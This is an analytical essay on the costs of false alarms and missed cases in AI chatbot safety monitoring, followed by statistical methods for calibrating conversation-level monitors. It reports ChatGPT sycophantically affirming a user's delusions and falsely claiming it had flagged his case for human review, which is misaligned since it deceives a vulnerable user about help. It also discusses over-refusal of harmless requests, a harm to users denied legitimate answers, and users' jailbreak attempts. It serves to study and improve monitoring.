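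These votes probably overstate how much refusals annoy ordinary users. A visitor to Chatbot Arena sees a refusal beside another model's response, often a full answer, and loses nothing by voting against the refusal. The analysis also made no causal adjustment for models refusing some kinds of request more than others.

The wording of a refusal matters too. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States each rated eight chatbot responses. For each response, they first read a question and a motive for asking it. One question, for example, was how to make fire without matches, and the person asking was either preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence of a crime. Participants then saw one of five kinds of response and rated it on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings implied by the published results.

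| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Refusal with a safer alternative | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Bare refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

Giving a reason recovered only about a fifth of the satisfaction lost through a refusal without explanation, while a partial answer recovered about three fifths. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that Wester and colleagues (2024) had already found brief denials without a reason more frustrating than informative ones. Explanations are worth giving, but most of the annoyance comes from not getting the answer.

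The partial answers were deliberately vague and gave users no sign that anything had been withheld, much like Fable 5's hidden safeguard. Participants still rated them slightly more transparent than refusals with a reason (4.4 compared with 4.3), but they were judging how open the answers seemed without knowing what had been left out. The reaction to Fable 5 suggests that these ratings could fall sharply if people found out. A partial answer that states its limits might avoid this problem, but Zheng and colleagues did not test one.

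Participants also didn't need the answers. A vague reply about fire-making is fine for someone pretending to be a camper, but it would be less useful to an administrator who needs a working script.

Participants' satisfaction depended mostly on whether the response matched their expectations, and hardly at all on whether their assigned motive was harmless. They rated satisfaction and expectations in the same survey, so the two ratings may partly measure the same feeling. If expectations do matter this much, warning users in advance should help. Anthropic now tells biologists that it doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional research, which may spare some of them frustration, though it doesn't remove any false alarms.

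### Rewording and leaving

Ratings don't show whether users continue after a refusal. Kireyev's study is the best evidence on this because it adjusts for what users asked. People who ask risky questions tend to have shorter conversations whatever the chatbot does, so a simple comparison can make refusals look more harmful than they are. For one model, Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. After the adjustment, Kireyev found a difference of only 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

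Chatbots' replies are partly random, so the same model may refuse a request from one user and answer a nearly identical request from another. Kireyev used this randomness to compare such cases in two large public collections of conversations, checking whether the user sent a second message. The analysis covered 15 models, some on two sets of traffic, and produced 13 reasonably precise estimates. In seven, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

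The original GPT-4 from March 2023 had the largest drop, and two later versions had smaller drops of 13.4 and 9.8 points. GPT-4o's drop was 7.6 points on general traffic and 2.9 points on a sample chosen to contain more risky prompts. A company with ordinary customers may therefore lose more of them per refusal than one whose users are testing the model's limits.

If a chatbot wrongly refused the first request in 2% of conversations, 2,000 out of 100,000 conversations would begin with a false refusal. If each refusal lowered the chance of a second message by 7.6 percentage points, about 150 users would stop because of it. That is a small share of all users, but the same people may be refused repeatedly.

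The estimates don't separate false alarms from justified refusals. Kireyev kept only prompts with some sign of risk, and many of the refusals were probably justified. When someone with a harmful request gives up, the refusal has worked. The study also covers only the first reply, so it can't show how users react to a block 90 turns into a conversation. It counts users who open a new conversation and try again as having stopped.

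A refusal can also harm users who continue the conversation. In one sample of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the messages that users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. About 17% used tactics typical of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules), compared with fewer than 5% after an answer. Some of these users surely had harmful aims, but others may have been rewording a harmless question. A monitor that reads the whole conversation may flag a toxicologist on her fourth attempt as an attacker, so rewording a question after one false alarm could cause another.

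Topic avoidance is harder to study because the logs don't include questions that people decide not to ask. The researchers' hesitation to use Fable 5 suggests that it happens, but nobody appears to have measured how often.

There is no good evidence on whether false alarms make people leave a service altogether. No company appears to have published figures on how many customers leave after false alarms, and no published experiment seems to have tested the question. Kireyev points out that such experiments are difficult because a company would have to answer risky requests it would normally refuse.

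The closest figures come from a study of a bank's chatbot by Li and colleagues (2020), which Kireyev cites. In 45% of cases where a customer abandoned the chatbot for good, it had failed only once to move the customer's task forward, and in 90% it had failed three times or fewer. These failures were not safety refusals. The percentages also cover only customers who left, so they can't establish that the failures drove them away, because customers who stayed may have had just as many.

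Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* includes an account of Fable 5 from Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models. He said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His account carries some weight because he hears from many customers, but his company benefits when people want to use several models, and his remark doesn't show how many users moved. Those who did may also have been reacting to the June suspension or the price.

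App ratings are even weaker evidence. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that the Play Store rating of Google's Gemini app fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars after an update in late August. Users complained that the app blocked fiction and even a question about converting a document to another format, and some said that one flagged message could delete an entire conversation. If that is true, it is among the most harmful false alarms a chatbot can raise. But the drop in rating is hard to interpret, because angry people are more likely to leave reviews, the update may have changed other things, and a person can give an app one star and keep using it. The article is also careless with dates, and dates one of its main sources to the day after the article itself was published.

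Anthropic may already have the data for a better test. It released the August biology update on its own apps and platform first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. If the delay was long enough, the company and its partners could compare how many biology customers stayed on the services with the new classifier and on those still without it. Customers differ between services, so the comparison would need to include changes over time, not just totals. Unlike the experiment Kireyev describes, this comparison would not require answering any more risky requests.

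## Alerts about self-harm and violence

False alarms and misses both do more harm in monitoring for self-harm and violence than in most other kinds of conversation monitoring, and detection is also harder. When a safeguard wrongly flags a biologist, she gets a weaker answer or none. After a false alarm about suicide or violence, a stranger may read the user's most private messages, or police may come to her door, while a missed case can end in a death.

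One difficulty is that the danger may build up over weeks. In March 2026, a 25-year-old man in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a breakup. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), he wrote about his former girlfriend's hobbies, the places she often went and his jealousy of other men, which are all common subjects after a breakup. Later messages threatened rape, murder and suicide, which made the earlier details about where she went look very different. The chatbot's safeguards may also be weaker by then, since OpenAI has admitted that they become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*.

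Harmless talk about distress also resembles talk that signals danger. "I can't do this any more" may come from someone planning suicide or from someone with too much homework, and a person who has recovered from a suicidal period describes it in much the same words as someone still in it. Other people in trouble never use such language. Common Sense Media (2025), an American group that assesses technology for families, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people.

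Tests of crisis detection often use simulated messages. Nelson (2025), for example, evaluated a filter from the health company Verily on 1,800 of them. A test like this can show whether a filter detects a crisis in a single message, but not whether it would detect one developing over a month.

### Crisis-line messages

The mildest response to an alert is to show a helpline number. OpenAI also has ChatGPT encourage distressed users to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases direct them to emergency help. If a false alarm brings up a helpline number, the user only has to glance at it. If the monitor misses a real crisis, someone could go without a number they would have called, though many people already know that helplines exist.

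California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, makes this response a legal duty for companion chatbots. Its broad definition covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must publish and maintain a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicidal or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. New York has required AI companions to have a similar protocol since November 2025. Neither law requires a company to tell a parent or the police.

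These laws give companies a reason to tolerate false alarms. A suicidal user who never saw a helpline number may have a legal claim, but a novelist who was shown one repeatedly does not. From July 2027, operators must also report to California each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That count will include false alarms, so a company could double it by lowering its alert threshold.

This is probably the right bias for a banner, provided that repeated messages do no harm. There is little evidence on whether they do. Nobody appears to have measured how distressed users respond to repeated crisis messages, or how many people contact the helplines that chatbots offer. Apart from habituation, the main worry is that users who confide something painful and get a phone number in return will feel brushed off. If so, even a correct alert could teach them which words to avoid, making the monitor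 less likely to detect their next crisis.

The best-known case of repeated referrals is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His family's lawyer told PolitiFact that ChatGPT "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said". OpenAI replied that the family's lawsuit quotes his chats selectively, and said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. We can't know what he would have done without those referrals, but if OpenAI's count is right, the case is a reason to doubt that a more sensitive monitor helps much when it only repeats the same message.

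### Guarded answers and ended conversations

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes several changes to ChatGPT's behavior that OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026. ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse when recent chats show warning signs of violence. OpenAI is working to apply the same limits to users it predicts are under 18, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause accounts after several such conversations.

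A false alarm about violence might lead a model to give vague answers to a student writing an essay on gun control, or to cut off someone who is angry at a violent ex-husband. Some users will get vague answers even without an alarm, because OpenAI's new limits on reconstructing past mass attacks apply to everyone, whatever their age or reason for asking.

Ending a conversation is a bigger loss for someone in distress than for a programmer, because the conversation itself may be helping. A comment under the essay *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* cites a peer-reviewed study in which 3% of the chatbot users interviewed said, without being asked, that the bot had prevented them from attempting suicide. The researchers collected the data in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and self-reports can't establish what would have happened without the bot. Still, it would be a mistake to assume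 that ending the conversation is the safe option.

A miss at this level means that the chatbot carries on as before, which can also do serious harm.

### The Allan Brooks conversations

For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged a user named Allan Brooks to believe that the world's fate was in his hands and that he had discovered critical flaws in the internet's security. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later analysed, with Brooks's permission, more than a million words of transcripts. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

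The tools were classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had built to study users' emotional well-being and had released publicly that March. Adler later ran some of them on parts of the transcripts. In one sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Futurism adds that more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. These results show that OpenAI already had a tool that could have raised an alert. They aren't evidence that anyone at the company ignored one, since OpenAI had not committed to using the classifiers in its products.

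The rates would be easier to interpret if they were compared with the same classifiers' rates on ordinary conversations. A chatbot may also agree unwaveringly with someone who is planning a holiday. If the agreement classifier flagged 40% of replies in harmless conversations, a single flag would be nearly useless, though a rate of 85% over many replies would still stand out.

A more sceptical tone, a different model or a suggestion to ask a friend might have been enough for Brooks, and nobody needed to call the police. If the alert had been false, and he really had found a security flaw, he would have faced some unwelcome scepticism. Missed alerts are hard to excuse when a false one would do so little harm.

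Brooks eventually realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely claimed that it was escalating the conversation for review, and later that it had submitted several critical flags and marked the case for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. A false promise like this may be worse than no response, because a user who thinks help is coming has less reason to look for it elsewhere.

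When Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the psychological harm, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. "A canned personalization response is not acceptable," he answered, and got another generic message about chatbots' factual errors. Although he was complaining to a company rather than reading a helpline banner, researchers who study crisis messages should look for similar anger at stock replies.

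### Human review

A reviewer can spot a joke or a film script that the monitor flagged by mistake, so human review prevents many worse errors. But it also reduces the user's privacy, because someone at the company reads the conversation. OpenAI limits reviewers' access to user information and has them look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. That context makes the decision more accurate, but a false alarm on one message can expose many others.

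Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a former reviewer, Sarah, who felt that she "read people's diaries for a living". Users can appeal a ban, but if a reviewer dismisses an alert about a user's messages, that user has nothing to appeal and may never learn that anyone read them.

According to the same article, the team is tiny and can't keep up with the disturbing content, so reviewers may read even a correct alert too late.

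### Notices to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI's parental controls let parents link their account to their teenager's, but not read the teenager's conversations. If the system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents by email, text message and push notification, sharing only the information they need to keep the teenager safe. In April 2026, OpenAI also announced that adults would soon be able to choose a trusted contact to receive notices about them.

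A false alarm sent to a teenager's parents can frighten the family and lead her to stop confiding in the chatbot. It could be dangerous if a parent is violent, or if the questions that follow force her to reveal that she is gay or pregnant. Leaving out the transcript helps, but the notice still suggests to her parents that something is wrong. Missing a real crisis is particularly bad for families who rely on the system, because a parent who expects a notice may assume that no notice means their child is safe.

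An outside test suggests that misses are currently the bigger problem. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 and promised to notify parents of dangerous chats. Common Sense Media tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and received no alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports a total of two alerts across 450 teen safety prompts, and says that OpenAI disputes the findings and defends its account-linking process.

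The share of emergencies the system misses can't be calculated from two alerts in 450 prompts, because several prompts may belong to one conversation and not every prompt about teen safety should bring a notice. The result for the linked accounts is easier to interpret. If 12 accounts each deserved an alert and none got one, the true sensitivity is probably below about 22%, because a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of missing all 12. That assumes the accounts were independent and linked correctly. OpenAI's monitors also use patterns of behaviour over time, and a new test account has little history, so the monitors might work better on real teenagers' accounts.

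The testers played teenagers in danger, so their results give no false alarm rate. The system may raise very few false alarms because it raises so few alerts. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* notes that parents who never link an account get no notices, even though their children still get the teen version.

### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself, according to police accounts in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. After human reviewers examined the account, OpenAI banned it for breaking the rules on violence but did not tell the police.

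Some OpenAI employees thought the messages showed a potential for real violence and urged the company to alert the police, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic. The company's policy at the time required signs of "credible and imminent planning", and OpenAI decided that the account did not meet that standard.

The monitor therefore worked here, whereas the parental alerts in the October test never arrived. The threshold that mattered at Tumbler Ridge was the one for calling the police, which was much higher than the one for a first alert. Lowering the first-alert threshold would have changed nothing, because people had already read the messages.

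The ban also did not stop the shooter from using a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed. OpenAI discovered the account after police released her name. When a banned user returns under another name, the new account has no history, so a monitor that looks for patterns over time has to start again.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister that February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible some months earlier. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to find a potential risk of imminent violence. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary said that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new rule. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and periodic checks of its automated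 thresholds.

In hindsight, it is easy to say which account OpenAI should have referred to the police. To judge the new rule, we would need to know how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone, and OpenAI has not published that number. If there were five, OpenAI should have called the police about all of them, but the choice would be much harder if there were 50,000.

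British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. The province alleges that reviewers recommended a referral, that company leaders refused, and that one call to the police could have prevented the attack. No court has tested these allegations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia. It also refused to give the province the chat records. An article later that month described alleged exchanges in which ChatGPT discussed how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*). Without the full records, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applied its old rule reasonably.

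The company had broken no clear reporting duty, because companies decide for themselves whether to report, according to CIPPIC. British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026).

### Police referrals since the change

A referral can work. OpenAI reported the Florida man to the FBI, and in May federal agents gave two months of his ChatGPT messages to the local sheriff's office. By then he was also threatening his former girlfriend's family. Police checked on her and found that he had been harassing her directly too. She had saved many of the messages he sent her, which gave police evidence independent of his ChatGPT messages. They arrested him that month, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received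 eight years' probation.

Even in this case, the evidence was incomplete. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that the man told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns. The sheriff's office received only his side of the conversation. An officer thought it showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting, and the harassment supports that reading. With a different user, ChatGPT's missing replies might have shown that the user was writing a thriller with its help.

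OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. It also gave no breakdown, so we don't know how many referrals led to an arrest, how many involved harmless people or whether the looser rule increased the total. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported more than 800 million weekly users in 2025. With that many users, 200 referrals would be about one for every four million. Even at that low rate, OpenAI may have made too many referrals or far too few.

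### The privacy case against wider reporting

Suppose one in a million of those 800 million users is seriously planning violence, and OpenAI's monitors and reviewers together identify all 800 of them. If they also refer one harmless user in 100,000 to the police, which would be a very low error rate, the police will investigate 8,000 harmless people, and only one referral in eleven will be correct.

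Each mistaken referral could cause serious harm. Police may search a home, and an encounter with armed officers can be deadly for someone in a mental health crisis. Adler mentions another distressed ChatGPT user who died in what he calls a "suicide-by-cop", a death in which someone provokes police into shooting. Adler doesn't suggest that a referral brought the police to that man, but a wider referral rule would send police to some people like him.

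Wider reporting could also make people less safe if it stops them from talking about violent thoughts. Someone who has such thoughts may be less likely to act on them if he can discuss them, and a chatbot he trusts can suggest professional help. If he expects a police visit, he may say nothing or use a model that runs on his own computer, where no company monitors the conversation. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

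The campaign site Against Behavioral Surveillance (2026) also objects to the monitoring itself. It argues that classifiers that infer users' emotional states profile people instead of filtering content, and that nobody has properly validated their categories. Without that validation, a company may be wrong about a user's state of mind even when its classifier works as designed. Better validation would address the second objection, but some users would object even to a perfectly accurate profile.

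Confidentiality has limits even in therapy, where it matters most. Since the *Tarasoff* case in the 1970s, California therapists have had a duty to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. But the duty applies to threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, and a therapist knows the patient. OpenAI's current rule doesn't require a named target, and the company's reviewers have usually never spoken to the user.

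These arguments are strongest against lowering the threshold for calling the police. They are much weaker reasons for OpenAI to withhold a more careful answer from someone like Brooks, or to not tell a parent that a teenager has explicitly described a plan to kill herself. They also don't justify keeping the results secret. OpenAI plans to start publishing safety reports in early 2027, and the most useful figure it could include is how many of its referrals police found groundless.

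## Testing the whole conversation instead of each turn

A company can limit false alarms by deciding what share of harmless conversations it is willing to flag, called its error budget, and setting the threshold to match. With a budget of 5% and 100 independent turns, the monitor can flag about 0.05% of harmless turns, or one in 2,000, according to the accumulation formula.

The table shows how much sensitivity this limit costs the two bell-curve monitors from the earlier examples.

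| d′ | Harmful turns caught at 5% false alarms per turn | Harmful turns caught at 0.05% per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 10% |
| 3 | 91% | 39% |

If the harm lasts for ten turns, the weaker monitor has about a 65% chance of catching it at least once.

A per-turn limit also suits only one length of conversation, because longer ones accumulate more false alarms. If false alarms cluster in a few conversations, the limit is stricter than the budget requires, so the monitor misses harm it could have caught within the budget.

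Judging each turn separately can also waste evidence that is spread across many turns. Suppose a harmful conversation has no obviously harmful turn, but each of its 100 turns scores, on average, half a standard deviation higher than usual. The per-turn threshold catches only 24% of such conversations. If the monitor adds up the 100 scores and tests the total, d′ is 5, and it catches practically all of them on the same 5% budget. But when ten turns are strongly harmful and the other 90 are ordinary, testing the total catches 64%, no better than the per-turn threshold.

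### Calibrating on the highest score

A company can avoid assuming that turns are independent by measuring whole conversations. It runs the monitor on every turn of a calibration set of past conversations that people have labelled harmless, and records the highest score in each conversation. A harmless conversation has a false alarm exactly when its highest score passes the threshold. If the company sets the threshold so that 5% of these highest scores exceed it, the monitor should therefore flag about 5% of harmless conversations.

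Clustering is no longer a problem, because a conversation with 30 high scores still contributes only one maximum. The same is true when text that stays in the context triggers repeated alarms.

The relevant sample size is the number of conversations, so 10,000 turns from 100 conversations provide only 100 cases. Gao (2026) makes this point about AI agents in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. Researchers usually validate agents' monitors on single checks, although false alarms burden the company by the task, and more data on single checks can't correct that mistake.

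But the budget is an average over all conversations, and long ones use up most of it. Suppose 90% of conversations have 5 turns, the rest have 200, and false alarms are independent from turn to turn. A single threshold that flags 5% of all harmless conversations then flags 1.2% of the short ones and 39% of the long ones. A company that wants to protect its heaviest users from false alarms needs a separate budget for long conversations, or a threshold that changes from turn to turn, which Schirmer and colleagues suggest for future work.

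### From a percentile to a guarantee

If the threshold is set so that five of 100 calibration conversations exceed it, the true false alarm rate will be above the 5% limit about 62% of the time. This happens because the calibration set is only a sample, and its highest scores may happen to be low. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) describes setting the threshold this way as a common practice and shows in simulations that it fails to keep the error rate below the limit.

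Conformal risk control corrects for this on average. The company:

1. chooses its budget, α;
2. counts, for each possible threshold, how many of the n calibration conversations would have a false alarm (k);
3. adds one to k, as if the next conversation were certain to have a false alarm too, and divides by n + 1;
4. picks the lowest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than α.

With 100 calibration conversations and a 5% budget, the largest allowed k is 4, because 5/101 is just under 5%. If the calibration conversations and the next harmless one all come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to have any rank when all 101 are ordered by their highest scores. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks in the top five, which has a 5/101 chance of happening.

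*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves a more general result for any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. A company could therefore limit the average share of a harmless conversation that a weaker model answers after a false alarm, instead of counting every flagged conversation equally.

The guarantee holds only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over both the next case and the random choice of calibration data. But a company normally calibrates once and then uses that threshold for months. In this example, there is a 44% chance that the threshold's actual false alarm rate is above 5%.

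The high-probability version limits that chance to a level the company chooses, δ. For each threshold, the company calculates an upper confidence bound on the true false alarm rate, then picks the lowest threshold whose bound is within the budget. For example, if the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing at most one false alarm in 100 conversations would be 3.7%, and the chance of at most two would be 11.8%. With δ at 5%, the company can therefore accept at most one false alarm in the calibration set.

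| Method, with 100 conversations and a 5% budget | False alarms accepted in calibration | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple percentile | 5 | 5.9% | 62% |
| Conformal risk control | 4 | 5.0% | 44% |
| High-probability version, δ = 5% | 1 | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The high-probability guarantee requires a higher threshold, so the monitor misses more harm. The average guarantee is probably enough for a helpline banner, while the high-probability one makes more sense when each false alarm has serious consequences. A larger calibration set reduces the difference between the two.

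### How many conversations it takes

The strictest threshold a calibration set can provide is its single highest score. The method fails if even that score is too low, which happens when none of the n conversations belongs to the top α of all harmless conversations. The probability of this is (1 − α)^n. Keeping it at or below δ requires

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

a condition that appears in *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) and in the newer work on AI monitors.

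| Budget (α) | Accepted chance of failure (δ) | Harmless conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 45 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

Conformal risk control needs fewer, 19 for a 5% budget and 999 for 0.1%, because it promises less.

A company with only these minimums can set a threshold, but it will usually be higher than necessary. With 59 conversations, the threshold is the highest score in the set, and the true false alarm rate averages 1.7%, so most of the 5% budget goes unused. In one of Gao's tests, 372 harmless requests were enough to allow 11 false alarms, for an average rate of about 3.2%. Another test had only 23 independent cases, fewer than the 29 that even a 10% budget requires, so Gao set no threshold and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

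Labelling errors are a bigger problem for small false alarm budgets than the table suggests. If 0.15% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 3,000 contains about four or five harmful ones, and these probably have some of the highest scores. With a 0.1% budget, the threshold is the highest score in the set, so one harmful conversation mislabelled as harmless could set it. The monitor would then miss any harmful conversation that scored lower. The labels on the highest-scoring calibration conversations therefore need the most careful checking.

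### Adding up evidence

Calibrating on the highest score controls false alarms but ignores the other scores, whereas sequential tests use every score. Abraham Wald developed the best-known sequential test during the Second World War, so that inspectors of military supplies could stop as soon as they had seen enough items to accept or reject a batch.

The test tracks the probability of the scores so far if the conversation is harmful, divided by their probability if it is harmless. This ratio starts at 1. Suppose a monitor gives each turn a high or a low score, and high scores occur on 10% of turns in harmless conversations and 40% in harmful ones, independently from turn to turn. A high score then multiplies the ratio by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a low score multiplies it by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3.

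| Turn | Score | Multiply by | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | High | 4 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Low | 2/3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | High | 4 | 7.1 |
| 5 | High | 4 | 28 |

Wald's test decides that a conversation is harmful if the ratio reaches an upper limit, and harmless if it reaches a lower one. For a 5% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, his formulas put the limits at 18 and about 0.1, so the test would raise an alert on turn 5. But six low scores in a row would take the ratio below the lower limit, and the test would stop. Stopping there makes sense when inspecting a crate of shells, but a conversation monitor that did so would miss any harmful turns that came after six turns of small talk.

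A monitor can drop the lower limit and keep testing. The ratio is then an e-process, a running measure of evidence. While the conversation is harmless, its expected value never exceeds 1, no matter when someone stops to check it. Jean Ville's 1939 inequality limits the chance that such a measure ever reaches 1/α to α. To keep the chance of a false alarm within 5%, the monitor raises an alert when the ratio reaches 20, however long the conversation lasts.

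Ville's inequality is easiest to understand as a bet. In a harmless conversation, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game. In the example, she quadruples her money 10% of the time and loses a third of it 90% of the time, so on average she breaks even. If she had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, she could stop there and make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

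*Who Drifted* (2026) tested this idea on a different monitoring problem, detecting when an AI model that grades other models has changed its standards. Repeating an ordinary statistical test raised false alarms on 67% to 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed, while an e-process did so on about 3%. The e-process also detected most of the real changes, including a subtle one that a conventional detector missed after calibration.

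The guarantee holds only if the probabilities are right. Suppose a toxicologist's harmless messages get high scores 20% of the time instead of 10%. The bet is no longer fair, because her ratio grows by a third per turn on average. If she kept talking, she would have about a 50% chance of eventually setting off the alert, despite the 5% limit. The company can allow for such differences by using the probability of each score given all the earlier ones, but it then has to estimate those probabilities from data.

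### Conversations with no end

An e-process also becomes slow to react after a long harmless stretch. In the example, 50 harmless turns with the expected five high scores leave the ratio at about 0.00001. If the conversation then became harmful, an alert would take 11 high scores in a row, compared with three at the start. Someone who has talked harmlessly to an AI companion for months could go through a crisis without the ratio coming near 20.

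CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, solves this problem by never letting the ratio fall below 1. It usually works with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

new total = max(0, old total + log of the latest score's ratio).

With the same limit of 20, three high scores in a row are now enough to raise an alarm at any point in the conversation. But every return to 1 creates another chance of a false alarm, so an endless conversation will certainly produce one. The company therefore sets the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one.

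In the example, a limit of 20 gives a false alarm roughly every 190 harmless turns, which is far too often. Raising the limit to 200 reduces this to roughly one every 2,000 turns, or about one every two months for a companion user with 950 turns a month. An alert would then take four high scores in a row instead of three, which is a small delay for so many fewer false alarms. CUSUM seems the natural choice for companion apps, where a false alarm budget per conversation means little.

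In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply CUSUM to risk scores from a model's internal activations to detect conversations heading for a harmful answer. With CUSUM, their system caught 88.7% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 7.9% of the harmless ones. Without it, the system caught 93.8% and wrongly flagged 13.8%, and it raised alerts earlier, on average 1.49 turns before the harmful answer instead of 1.11. They conclude that CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms.

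Both versions have a d′ of about 2.6, though, so a higher threshold might have suppressed the false alarms just as well. The conversations averaged only about five turns, which left little evidence to accumulate.

This version of CUSUM might also raise more false alarms in longer conversations. It subtracts the average harmless score at each turn, so the total has no tendency to fall in a harmless conversation. Because the total also can't go below zero, random variation will slowly push it up. Subtracting slightly more at each turn would make harmless turns lower the total on average, as they do in the standard version.

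### Accumulated evidence or a single threshold

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) combines an e-process with calibration on the highest value. As an AI agent works through a problem, the method uses another model's step-by-step scores to predict whether the final answer will be wrong. At each step, a small classifier estimates the evidence ratio from all the scores so far. Because an estimated ratio may not be a fair bet, the researchers record the highest ratio in each successful calibration run and set the limit with the high-probability method instead of using 1/α.

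They tested this on six sets of mathematics problems and general or medical questions, with a fifth of the data for calibration. It kept the false alarm rate within budget on all six, and no other method that did so caught more failures. A few hundred calibration runs were enough. On HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a 40% budget gave these results:

| Method | Failures caught | False alarm rate | d′ |
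|---|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% | 1.3 |
| Raw score, calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% | 0.8 |
| Raw score, uncalibrated threshold | 84% | 60% | 0.7 |

The higher d′ suggests that the accumulated ratio is a better score and that the gain doesn't come only from a different threshold. E-valuator was also faster on a set of mathematics problems. With a 30% budget, it stopped failing runs after an average of 5.5 steps, compared with at least 6.8 for the alternatives. But no company could run a safety monitor with budgets this large, and none of the six datasets involves safety.

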